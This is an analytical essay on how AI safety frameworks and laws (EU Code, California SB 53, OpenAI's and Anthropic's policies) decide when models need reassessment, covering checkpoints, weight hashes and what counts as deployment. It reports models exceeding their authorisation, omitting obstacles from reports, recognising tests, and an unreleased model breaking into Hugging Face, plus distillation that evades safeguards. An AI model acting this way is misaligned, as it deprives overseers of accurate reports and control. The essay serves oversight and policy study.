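The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, comes closest to a checkable rule on when a model can inherit an earlier model's safety assessment. Under the Code, a developer may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. Normally, the reference model has gone through the Code's full risk process, the developer has found its risks acceptable, and the European AI Office has received a report on it. The developer makes the comparison separately for each risk, and three conditions apply.

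1. The developer does not reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. On relevant lightweight benchmarks, the new model scores no higher than the reference model, apart from a negligible margin.
3. The developer knows of no difference in the model's design, capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could be expected to increase the risk.

For a model that qualifies, the developer does not have to bring in independent outside evaluators for that risk. OpenAI also cites the provision as grounds for leaving a model's report unchanged at its periodic review. The idea has spread beyond the Code. METR (2025) released a template safety framework for any developer to copy, and it has a section under the same heading.

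A reviewer can check the benchmark condition by comparing two sets of scores, without knowing what anyone expected. The condition is also strict. If the Chrome and V8 test counted as a relevant benchmark, the developer could not reuse GPT-6 Astra's cyber risk assessment for GPT-6.2 Astra, because the newer model scored higher (53.5 against 31.5). Most models that qualify will be smaller or cheaper versions of models already assessed, and these are the cases where a developer can most safely save effort.

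The comparison is less reliable when the benchmark is weak. If the reference model already scores 99 percent, its successor can be much more capable and still appear equal. A model that recognises a test may also behave differently during it, which makes equal scores weaker evidence of equal ability. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of such recognition than GPT-6 Astra. The other two conditions are supposed to catch these cases, but both depend on what the developer foresees or knows.

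### A third of the original compute

The European Commission's 2025 guidelines use a compute threshold to decide who is responsible when an outside company modifies a model. The company becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model if the modification uses more than one third of the compute used to train the original. If the original posed systemic risk, the company also takes on the duties for such models, including risk assessment.

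If a model was trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, a company that modifies it becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of that compute, or 1 × 10^25 FLOP. A software company that fine-tunes the model on legal documents with 2 × 10^21 FLOP uses one five-thousandth of the compute needed to become a provider. If the modifier does not know the original's compute and cannot estimate it, the Commission instead sets the cutoff at a third of the 10^25 FLOP threshold for systemic risk, about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission acknowledged that few modifications would currently qualify.

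The one-third rule does not apply to a developer's changes to its own model. The Commission considers that a model's life begins with its large pretraining run and that anything the same provider later builds on that run is part of the same model. A developer could therefore release five versions under five names and still have one model under European law, but it would have to assess and limit systemic risk throughout that model's life. The useful question is then whether the risk has changed since the last assessment.

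### What cheap changes achieve

A rule based on training cost works only if small amounts of training make small differences. Wei, Stroebl, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this for hacking in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*. They gave an imagined attacker five ways to improve an agent built on Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model with 32 billion parameters: more attempts at each task, more steps per attempt, better prompts, a better workflow, and fine-tuning the model on its own successes. The test was InterCode CTF, a set of beginner-level "capture the flag" exercises in which the agent must break into a system or decode a file to find a hidden string. With up to eight hours on a single H100 chip and no outside help, the attacker could raise the agent's performance by more than 40 percent of its starting value.

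Eight hours on an H100 is at most 2.8 × 10^19 FLOP. The code-focused part of the original model's training alone covered about 5.5 trillion tokens, which takes roughly 10^24 FLOP by the usual formula. The attacker therefore used less than a ten-thousandth of the compute that would have made it a provider under the one-third rule. The exercises are easy, and a 40 percent gain on them does not make the model a serious attacker. But the amount of compute used gave no indication of the change's effect.

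Models can perform better without further training. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the UK AI Security Institute (2026) ran models through simulated attacks, including a 32-step intrusion into a company network. Raising the amount of text a model could process during an attempt from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 percent, with no change to the weights or training compute. Developers also build new products around finished models. In September 2026, OpenAI introduced "dots", always-on agents powered by GPT-6 Astra, and described them in an appendix to that model's existing system card.

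Distillation can bypass a parent model's safeguards as well as the compute count. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin, Hughes and colleagues (2026) asked a protected frontier model harmless chemistry questions, then trained open models on its answers. On hazardous chemistry tasks, this closed about 40 percent of the gap between the open model and an unrestricted frontier model. No individual answer was dangerous, so a filter on the protected model's outputs would have had nothing to block.

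Other experiments show that fine-tuning has limits. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to make OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss as dangerous as they could before its release. They used reinforcement learning with web browsing on biological threat tasks, and trained it separately on hacking exercises. The resulting models still did worse than OpenAI's o3, which was itself below the company's High capability level in both fields. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper, Anthony and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models then resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text. They could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example by a search tool.

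These results suggest that what the parent model has already learned matters more than how much is spent on fine-tuning. Fine-tuning costs less when it draws out something the parent has nearly learned than when it has to teach something missing. The gpt-oss experiment also points to a sounder basis for inheritance than OpenAI's footnote. If a developer has tried hard to make the parent dangerous and failed, it has evidence about many of the descendants that others might produce. OpenAI's framework mentions this kind of fine-tuning for models whose weights it will release. OpenAI could also use it to test a closed model that it plans to keep training.

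The Commission needed a way to assign legal duties, and the one-third rule does this adequately because it avoids treating every small firm that fine-tunes a model as a frontier developer. But a compute threshold is a poor test of whether anyone should look at the model again. Suppose a developer trained a model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP and found it below High in cybersecurity. The developer then uses a thousandth as much compute on reinforcement learning with hacking exercises, and the model's score rises from 50 to 70 percent, where 75 would indicate High.

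| Rule | Result for the updated model | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's clause on updates | Covered if the gain is significant and unexpected; the general test may cover it in any case | A forecast dated before the training |
| OpenAI's footnote | The exemption lapses if staff have reason to believe the gain is significant | The scores, and an agreed meaning of "significant" |
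| SB 53 | A new transparency report is due if the model is "substantially modified" | The developer's published criterion, if it has one |
| EU Code | The developer cannot reuse the earlier result for cyber risk | The two scores |
| One-third rule | An outside company that did this training would not become a provider | The compute records |

The Code gives the most useful answer, using evidence that any developer would already have. But it would give the same answer for a rise from 5 to 10 percent, when the model is still far from dangerous. A developer that often released small updates would want some allowance for harmless gains, and would then have to stop those gains from adding up.

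### What a successor to GPT-6.1 Astra inherits

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), which quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, reports that the model fell short on staying within the scope of its authorisation and on telling users what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* reports that OpenAI is investigating what caused the problems and hopes to reuse the base model for future GPT-6 models, though no such training run is confirmed. GPT-6.2 Astra came out seven weeks after the announcement and could be one of those models, but its name and release date don't prove it.

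What a successor inherits depends on where its training branches off. A base model is normally the network after pretraining. If OpenAI starts again from that point and changes the post-training, the successor keeps the knowledge from pretraining and may lose the bad habits. If OpenAI continues from the finished GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor also starts with the bad habits, and further training has to remove them. An outsider who hears only that the two models share a base cannot tell how much of the earlier model's testing is relevant.

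OpenAI's footnote exempts the successor only if OpenAI determined that GPT-6.1 Astra was below High. That seems unlikely for a planned upgrade to a model already at Critical in cybersecurity. If the successor is a frontier model, it needs a capability assessment before external deployment, whatever model it was built from. In California, the sensible reading is that the first release from such a line counts as new, though a developer might want to call it a lightly modified version of an existing model. No report on GPT-6.1 Astra would have been due, since OpenAI never deployed it. European law would treat the two as a single model if they came from the same pretraining run, but GPT-6.1 Astra would still make a poor reference under the Code because OpenAI judged it unfit to release.

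These rules would bring the successor's capabilities under review, but OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it behaved, not because it was too capable. The Preparedness Framework covers behaviour less fully, mainly by contemplating a separate safeguards report on misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) once a model reaches High or Critical in any category. Its scope clause does not require OpenAI to check a successor for the fault that got its predecessor shelved.

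The results for GPT-6.2 show why such a check would be useful. In a passage that thezvi quotes, OpenAI reports that both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra, the last Astra model it released, to omit known obstacles when describing their work. The contents list of OpenAI's system card also includes a section headed "Blocker Deception". The omissions resemble one of the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra, which could be due to a shared base or to similar post-training on different bases. To find out whether the fault was passed down, a reviewer would need results from the same tests on GPT-6.1 Astra and the identity of the checkpoint from which GPT-6.2's training began.

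## Checkpoints: whether the version tested is the version released

Even within a single release, a developer may test one version of a model and ship another, because testing usually begins before training ends. A framework therefore has to specify which checkpoints the developer must test during training and how much a model can change after a test before the results stop applying.

### One name, several sets of weights

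On April 7, 2026, Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, and people later disagreed about whether it was any better at hacking than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) traces part of the disagreement to the name "Mythos Preview", which referred both to an early internal checkpoint and to the much stronger version that the partners received. Testers had run some benchmarks on the early checkpoint. On an index that Epoch AI built from about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, the partners' version was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, while GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. The early checkpoint was very close to GPT-5.5, so people judging that version could reasonably see little difference between the two companies' models.

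The released version can also be the weaker one. OpenAI demonstrated its reasoning model o3 in December 2024 and released it the following April. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* quotes ARC Prize, which runs a set of reasoning puzzles for AI, as saying that every released tier of o3 was smaller than the version it had benchmarked. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the production model was "more optimized for real-world use cases" and for speed.

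Test conditions can also make a difference. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reports that OpenAI obtains its published scores under the best possible conditions, and that the models in ordinary ChatGPT may differ slightly. Using the best conditions is appropriate when testing for dangerous abilities, since a determined attacker will also look for them.

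Developers have good reasons to start testing early. Some of the deeper tests in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, such as laboratory studies and expert red-teaming, take a long time, while post-training can continue until shortly before launch. A developer that waited for the final weights would have to delay the release or rush the tests. Safeguards such as tighter security also take time to build, so the developer needs a warning before the model is finished. A model can also do damage before release, as OpenAI's unreleased model did when it broke into Hugging Face.

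### Which checkpoint to test during training

OpenAI's current promise about checkpoints is one sentence long. If its forecasts and threat models (its accounts of how severe harm could come about) suggest that a model could pose a severe risk during development, OpenAI "will select an appropriate checkpoint during development" and bring it under the framework. The promise doesn't define "appropriate" or set a date for the tests, and one checkpoint is enough to satisfy it. The framework's automated tests are due only before deployment, which could be months after OpenAI saved the checkpoint. Nobody has to record why OpenAI chose one checkpoint over another.

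The first version of the framework, labelled Beta, had a more definite rule. OpenAI (2023) promised to run its evaluations as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in capability before, during and after training. That included whenever there was a ">2x effective compute increase or major algorithmic breakthrough". The 2x threshold set a minimum for testing, and judgment about what counted as non-trivial could only add more tests.

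Suppose the last model that OpenAI evaluated had an effective compute of E, and a new training run will reach 10E at a steady rate over 100 days. The Beta text doesn't specify where the doubling starts, but the natural reading is from the last evaluation. The run passes 2E on day 20, 4E on day 40 and 8E on day 80, so OpenAI would have to run three rounds of tests during training and another at the end. A reviewer with the compute log and the dated test results could see whether a round was missing. The Beta version also provided for audits of the evaluations by qualified third parties, although OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group would decide how often.

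The same rule would have been hard to keep. Staff have to give a checkpoint from the middle of pretraining some post-training before they can learn much about what it could do. OpenAI had also promised to test versions fine-tuned for particular kinds of misuse, with no safeguards in place. With four risk categories and four rounds of tests, that could mean sixteen specially trained models for one run. If each round took three weeks, the tests that began on day 20 would end on day 41, when the next round was already due. OpenAI would have had to halt an expensive run or let it continue without the results.

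Effective compute is also hard to estimate, and like other compute thresholds, the twofold rule could miss a model that improved sharply after a little reinforcement learning. The Beta version relied on the judgment of OpenAI's staff for such a model, and the present version does too. But the present version sets no minimum for testing, so OpenAI could test one checkpoint, or none, and still keep its promise.

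The clause may change when OpenAI finishes rewriting the framework. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company is adding safeguards earlier in development and applying tougher ones when it scales up post-training. In its September 2026 post on safety cases, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation "before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". This at least specifies an event, and it would be easy to apply to a run that stops and restarts. But a run that never stops is always continuing, so a reviewer would need a schedule to tell when the next document was due. OpenAI presents the post as initial guidelines, so nobody can yet hold the company to it.

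### When the results carry over

The Preparedness Framework calls for capability tests on the "deployment candidate model", the version that OpenAI expects to release. It doesn't require OpenAI to stop training the candidate once testing has begun, or explain what should happen if the candidate changes. OpenAI deliberately runs its capability tests on a variant that hardly ever refuses. That variant may have different weights from the released version, but this difference should make the results more cautious. There is no similar reason to expect cautious results if OpenAI trains the model further after the tests.

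In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). The same report said that OpenAI had tested checkpoints, versions that it then trained further, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. A former technical employee called this bad practice. OpenAI replied that these checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that the company described them as "near final".

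OpenAI's position is reasonable up to a point. Testers may learn more from a month with a nearly finished model than from three days with the finished one. A little more training is also unlikely to matter if the checkpoint scored far below the danger threshold. But "near final" describes how much training is left, and readers need to know how much the model's abilities can still change. The current framework, which OpenAI published four days after Semafor's article, sets no limit on either.

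System cards have not always made clear which version of a model their results describe. When OpenAI released the full o1 model in December 2024, thezvi complained in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* that the card's data did not seem to come from the released model. For a 2026 model, a commenter in the online discussion *GPT-5.5 released* relays a finding by Apollo Research about "the evaluated checkpoint". That phrase limits the finding to the weights Apollo tested, but readers can't tell from it whether customers received the same weights. A card could make this clear by identifying the checkpoint used for each set of results and the checkpoint that was released.

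### What ten attempts can show

The UK's AI Security Institute has published results for two checkpoints of Mythos Preview on the same test. That test, The Last Ones, is the institute's 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human an estimated 20 hours. In the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. It could not complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial control systems. The institute later received a newer checkpoint and reported the results in the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

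| Simulation | Earlier checkpoint | Newer checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | 3 of 10 attempts completed | 6 of 10 attempts completed |
| Cooling Tower | None completed | 3 of 10 attempts completed |

The success rate on The Last Ones doubled from three in ten attempts to six in ten, but ten attempts are too few to measure a rate well. The 95 percent confidence intervals run from about 7 to 65 percent for the first rate and from about 26 to 88 percent for the second. If the two checkpoints were equally able and nine of their twenty attempts succeeded, chance alone would produce a gap of three or more successes about 37 percent of the time.

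The Cooling Tower results strengthen the case for a real improvement. If the earlier checkpoint also had ten attempts at it, the newer one made nine of the twelve completions across the two simulations. Equally able checkpoints would produce a split at least that favourable to the newer one only about 3 percent of the time. Epoch AI's wider set of benchmarks also suggests an improvement. The newer checkpoint was very probably better at these attacks, though ten attempts on each simulation are too few to show by how much. The institute concluded that later iterations of one model can meaningfully change its estimates of what frontier models can do.

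A developer could use the same arithmetic to avoid further testing. With only the results for The Last Ones, it could truthfully report no statistically significant difference between the two checkpoints and apply the old assessment to the new one. A small test nearly always gives that result, whether or not the model has changed. At the usual 5 percent significance level, a tester needs about 42 attempts with each checkpoint to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real rise from 30 to 60 percent, and about 350 for a rise from 30 to 40 percent. The institute allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, so even the smaller test could use more than 4 billion tokens per checkpoint.

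Testers can learn more from each attempt by counting the steps completed, because failing at step 31 is very different from failing at step 3. They still have to decide, before seeing the results, how large a difference would matter.

### A hash of the weights

A developer can prove that two sets of weights are the same without showing them to anyone. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing a single bit of the file gives a different string, and nobody can feasibly construct another file that gives the same string. The developer computes the hash of the checkpoint when testing begins and publishes it with the results. At release, it hashes the weights on its servers. If the two strings match, the weights are identical. If the institute's first post and the partners' copy of Mythos Preview had both carried a hash, the partners would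 have known immediately that the published results were for a different version.

Someone still has to confirm that the second hash comes from the model that customers use. Anyone can do this for an open-weight model by downloading it. For a model that runs only on the developer's servers, a reviewer needs access to those servers. If a product uses several models together, the reviewer needs a hash for each.

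A matching hash shows only that the weights are the same. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) describes a comparison of companies that host OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. Each host's version was run 32 times on a mathematics competition, and the scores differed surprisingly between hosts. Serving software and settings can cause such differences but don't change a hash of the weights, so the developer would have to record them separately, along with the model's tools and standing instructions.

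A hash mismatch is even less informative, because a trivial edit changes the hash as completely as a month of training does. Quantizing the model changes it, and so does training a test variant that hardly ever refuses requests. If a framework required matching hashes, almost no release would pass, so a developer needs a way to account for the differences.

### A record of later training

The developer could keep a dated list of everything it did to the weights after the test, with the hash before and after each step. In an invented example, a developer runs a full assessment on a checkpoint whose hash begins with 7c1e and releases the model three weeks later.

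| Date | Hash before | Work done | Hash after |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 3 | 7c1e | Full assessment begins | 7c1e |
| June 9 | 7c1e | Fine-tuning on the layout of answers | b402 |
| June 16 | b402 | Reinforcement learning on programming tasks | e95a |
| June 22 | e95a | Quantization for cheaper use | 10df |
| June 24 | 10df | Release | 10df |

Each row begins with the previous row's final hash, so a missing step would leave a visible break. If the released model's hash began with 88b1, a reviewer would know somebody had changed the weights without recording it. The list also helps the reviewer decide what to test again. The work on answer layout probably didn't make the model more dangerous, but the programming tasks could well have made it better at hacking.

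Records of this kind already exist in some form. OpenAI has agreed to give Apollo Research training checkpoints and "training intervention records" for its pilot assessment, as thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. A reviewer could use both to trace a released model back to the tested one. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information from its reports, but a reviewer could still publish whether the chain of hashes was complete without revealing how OpenAI trains its models.

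The list of what the developer did doesn't show what the model learned from it. A description such as "programming tasks" may cover anything from spreadsheet formulas to breaking into servers.

### A short repeat test

The remaining step is to run part of the assessment again on the released version, with a tolerance that the developer sets in advance. The old results should carry over only if the new test rules out an increase larger than that tolerance. If they stood unless the new test found a significant difference, a developer would gain by testing as little as possible.

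Suppose the tested checkpoint completes 30 percent of a set of hacking tasks, and the developer will accept a rise of at most ten percentage points in the released version. If each version succeeds in three of ten attempts, the estimated difference is zero, but the margin of error is about 40 points either way. That is too wide to rule out a ten-point rise, so the developer can't apply the tested checkpoint's results to the released version. If the two versions are equally able, the developer needs about 260 attempts with each to have an 80 percent chance of ruling out a ten-point rise with 95 percent confidence.

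Running that many attempts is practical only if the tasks are short. The AI Security Institute allows 2.5 million tokens per attempt on its suite of narrower cyber tasks, a fortieth of its limit for the network simulations. But Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks in that suite every time, so those tasks could not show whether another checkpoint was stronger. A useful repeat test needs short tasks that the tested checkpoint still often fails.

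Even a well-designed repeat test covers only the abilities that the developer thought to include. The developer can use the list of later training to choose which tests to repeat, such as hacking tests after extra training in programming or chemistry tests after extra training in chemistry. A capability test also doesn't show whether the released version still refuses dangerous requests and stays within its instructions, so the developer has to check this on the version it releases, with its safeguards switched on.

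## What counts as deployment: public release, limited access and internal use

Most assessments are due before deployment, so a developer and its critics can agree on every test result but disagree about whether the tests were done in time. A model usually reaches staff first, then a few outside partners, then the public. California's law and the companies' policies attach duties to different steps in this sequence.

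### From the sandbox to open weights

Under SB 53, a developer deploys a frontier model when it makes the model available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. One customer is enough. Access given primarily so that the third party can help develop or evaluate the model doesn't count. OpenAI's and Anthropic's scope clauses have no comparable definition, so the last two columns of this table rely on the ordinary meaning of the clauses' wording.

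| Stage | "Deployed" under SB 53? | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and tests in a sandbox, a closed-off computer environment | No | Covered if OpenAI forecasts a possible severe risk and selects a checkpoint | Not covered unless the model is also in internal use |
| Use by staff | No, but separate duties apply | Covered if it is a "significant" agent that substantially advances the capability frontier | Covered if Anthropic determines that its risks significantly exceed those already reported |
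| Access for selected partners | Yes, unless they mainly develop or evaluate the model | Covered if it is a frontier model | Unclear, because the clause refers to "publicly deployed" models |
| Public preview | Yes | Covered if it is a frontier model | Covered |
| General release after a preview | Yes, but a new report is due only for a substantially modified model | Covered again if conditions of use change significantly | Already covered |
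| Open weights | Yes | Covered if existing reports no longer reasonably apply | Covered, with no separate rule for weights |

For Anthropic, "covered" means that the model goes into the next scheduled Risk Report.

Partner access is the hardest case to classify. When Anthropic gave selected partners Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, whether this counted as deployment under SB 53 depended on what the partners were doing. Searching their own software for flaws was use, but only measuring how well the model found flaws was evaluation. A partner could easily do both, and the law doesn't specify whether the "primary purpose" is the developer's or the partner's.

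A model that only partners can use hardly counts as "publicly deployed" under Anthropic's policy. It might still be covered as an internal model, since staff nearly always use a model before partners do. But Anthropic limits the part of the clause on internal models to the risks of high-stakes misalignment and automated research and development. A model whose main danger was helping people make biological weapons could therefore be released to fifty partners without being included in a Risk Report for that reason. Anthropic may well treat partner access as public in practice, and it could make this clear by adding one sentence to the policy.

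### An "experimental" release

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental to developers and paying subscribers on March 25, 2025, and opened it to free users within days. It didn't publish a model card, its equivalent of a system card. In early April, Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on the Gemini models, told TechCrunch that Google considered the release experimental and would publish the card when the model became generally available. She said the company wanted to put the model out in a limited way, collect feedback and improve it, and that it had already done safety tests and adversarial red-teaming.

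Google published a card in mid-April, about three weeks after the launch, and declared the model generally available on June 17. The card came two months before general availability, within the schedule Google had described. Google's safety framework gave some support to that schedule. The version then in force required the company to approve a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before "general availability deployment" of a model that had reached one of Google's critical capability levels.

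But Google had also joined the voluntary commitments that the White House announced in July 2023, under which companies would publish reports on all significant new public releases. A model that anyone can use for free is publicly released in the ordinary sense, whatever the company calls it. Calling a model "experimental" warns users that it may be unreliable but doesn't limit who can use it or what they can do with it.

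SB 53 was not yet law, but under its definition Google would have deployed the model on March 25 and owed its transparency report that day. Google could have claimed the exception for evaluation because it was collecting feedback, but people who used Gemini to write code were not primarily evaluating it. Developers also collect feedback on nearly every release, so accepting that argument would exempt almost all of them.

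OpenAI had recently done much the same. Its deep research agent, which searches the web and writes reports, reached paying subscribers on February 2, 2025, and the system card followed on February 25. In April, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* said the company had published its findings "with" releases that included deep research, and promised to continue doing so "with each frontier model release". If "with" allows a three-week gap, the promise does little to help readers decide whether to use a model in the first weeks after its release.

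Both cases concern publication. Either company may have finished its tests on time, but an outsider could not tell. The date when people outside the company could first use a model for their own work is usually public, so it is a better starting point for both duties than the date when the company drops the word "experimental".

### The same model with different safeguards

Anthropic offers one model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, with different safeguards. Suppose the company had assessed and released only the version with stricter safeguards, then a month later gave some customers access to the other. The weights would be the same, but those customers could do things that the first version prevented.

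Replacing a filter that runs alongside a model does not change the model itself, so under SB 53 the second version would probably not count as "substantially modified" or need a new transparency report. If the developer had instead trained the safeguards into the weights, loosening them would change the model, and a new report might be due. Whether the law required a new report would then depend on how the developer had built the safeguards, even if customers could see no difference. A transparency report must also describe the generally applicable restrictions on using the model, and the description in the first report would no longer be accurate for everyone.

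Anthropic's trigger for an analysis between Risk Reports depends on whether a publicly deployed model is "significantly more capable". It is hard to say that of a version with the same weights but looser safeguards. The policy covers safeguards separately. After a Risk Report describes a protection, Anthropic promises either to keep its practice in line with the description or to track and report noteworthy changes, generally in a later Risk Report. It also says it should make a strong attempt to keep lasting changes from significantly increasing risk. A reader might therefore learn that a safeguard was loosened months after the change reached customers.

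OpenAI's framework has the most useful clause for this case. It covers a significant change in the conditions of an existing deployment that makes the existing Capabilities Report or Safeguards Report "no longer reasonably applicable". If OpenAI changed a filter that the Safeguards Report's argument relied on, it would have to redo that report. It could keep the Capabilities Report, because it tests capability on a variant that hardly ever refuses.

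"Reasonably" leaves room for judgment, but a reviewer can list the protections the Safeguards Report relies on and compare them with those now running for each group of customers.

The size of the group with access matters a great deal. Suppose the public sends a model 10,000 dangerous requests a month and a filter stops 99 percent of them, so the model answers 100. If the developer weakens the filter to stop only 95 percent, the model answers 500. But if the weaker filter applies only to 200 vetted customers, who together send 20 dangerous requests a month, the change adds fewer than one answer a month. Opening the weaker version to everyone should therefore require a fresh look at the safeguards, but adding a 201st vetted customer should not.

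Developers sometimes add customers one at a time. OpenAI (2026), for example, reported in July that it had admitted Hugging Face to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. Requiring a new assessment for each admission would be excessive. A workable clause would require one when the developer creates a new class of users, changes the rules for admission to an existing class, or removes a protection that its last assessment relied on. Tightening a safeguard would not normally require a new assessment, although a tighter filter can disrupt other protections and may need a quick check.

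### Harm without a release

The model that OpenAI was testing when its systems broke into Hugging Face had no users outside the company. OpenAI first called it a "pre-release model" on July 21, 2026, and a week later described it as an internal research prototype it had never intended to release publicly. A released model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also involved in the break-in. OpenAI deactivated the prototype afterwards.

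The change of description matters because OpenAI's clause on frontier models covers only those it plans to deploy externally, which fits a pre-release model but not a research prototype. The clause on agents deployed only internally is also a poor fit, because people were testing the prototype rather than using it for practical work. The remaining clause, on checkpoints during development, depends on OpenAI's own forecasts. The prototype would not count as deployed under SB 53, and a model in testing is probably not "internally deployed" under Anthropic's wording.

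All these rules assume that risk grows as more people get access. But a model may have fewer safeguards in a sandbox than at any later time, because testers remove them to measure its full ability. OpenAI says it deliberately ran the evaluation without the filters it uses in its products. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which the Attorney General of California filed in November 2026, alleges that during training and experiments OpenAI omits or removes the protections that its released models have. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

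The state brought the case under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which can apply to harm whether or not anyone has deployed a model. Those laws may help people harmed by a test, but they don't specify which assessment a developer should finish before the test begins. A developer can't complete a full assessment before the first test, because the tests are part of the assessment, but it can check the sandbox and the monitoring first. The safety documentation that OpenAI proposed in September for reinforcement learning runs would make training itself a trigger.

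### When internal use counts

SB 53 doesn't count internal use as deployment, but it gives large developers separate duties for it. Their frameworks must describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also describe how they review assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of these internal risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set.

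The last duty applies to "any assessment", so it doesn't itself require one. If a developer's framework doesn't call for assessing an internal model, the summary can leave that model out. The public can't check for such omissions, because the law exempts the summaries from public records requests. The law also doesn't define "extensively".

Like the law, OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework addresses the risk of models circumventing oversight, but it applies the company's assessment process to internally deployed models only "in some cases", which it doesn't identify. The relevant example, in the company's Preparedness Framework, is an agentic system that represents a substantial increase in the capability frontier, "including significant agents deployed only internally".

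That example applies only if the system is an agent, the agent is significant, and the increase is substantial. A powerful model that only answers staff questions is not obviously an agent. A second agent as strong as the first might not be a substantial increase, even if the company gave it far more access. If a system does meet all three conditions, the automated tests come before deployment, so OpenAI should finish them before staff start using the agent, even if it is meant only for them.

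The safeguards the framework requires also depend on the type of danger. At the High level for biology and chemistry, OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before external deployment. At High for cybersecurity, it adds safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment". At High for AI self-improvement, the framework's table requires only security controls. This is odd, because a model that speeds up AI research could do much of its harm inside the company building its successor. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text, makes the same point and tentatively proposes that internal deployment of such models should also trigger misalignment safeguards.

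Anthropic's clause on internal models addresses that danger more directly, because automated research is one of the two risks it covers and a Risk Report must at least include any model used for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". If Anthropic determines between reports that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than any model it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. In the next Risk Report, it must also review any decisions it made between reports to start using covered models internally.

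A company has reasons to resist this. An analysis of an unreleased model may reveal its capabilities to competitors, and staff may still be changing the model every week. Anthropic has accepted these drawbacks for models it judges risky enough. But the 30 days start only when Anthropic makes that judgment, so the model may already have been in use for some time.

Google DeepMind had already promised to review safety cases before external launches of models that reached its critical capability levels. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it extended that approach to "large-scale internal deployments" of models that reached advanced levels for machine learning research and development. A review before deployment is better than a report afterwards if the danger is that the model will interfere with the company's own work. But Google, like OpenAI, did not give a numerical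 threshold for "large-scale".

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5, 2026. As a precaution, it treated the model as High in cybersecurity, which it had not done for any earlier model. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, claimed that OpenAI had not put in place the misalignment safeguards its framework required for large-scale internal deployment. It argued that this broke SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

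That month, Fortune reported OpenAI's reply that the safeguards were needed only if a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions without human direction. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability in proxy tests and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed. The company said it was confident it had complied with the law. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, responded that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

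Each side can cite a different column of the same OpenAI table. The safeguards column requires protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" and doesn't mention autonomy. The risk column describes a danger that arises "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". OpenAI reads that condition as applying to the safeguards too, which is not unreasonable, since the safeguards exist to deal with the risk listed beside them.

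The rest of the framework favours the Midas Project's reading. OpenAI usually puts limits on a safeguard in the safeguards column, as it does with "for external deployment". It also lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims that can show that a misaligned model would be safe. OpenAI would have little reason to list this claim if it did not have to make that case for models without autonomy. On this reading, OpenAI owed a safeguards report for any large-scale internal deployment, but its evidence about autonomy could have met much of that requirement.

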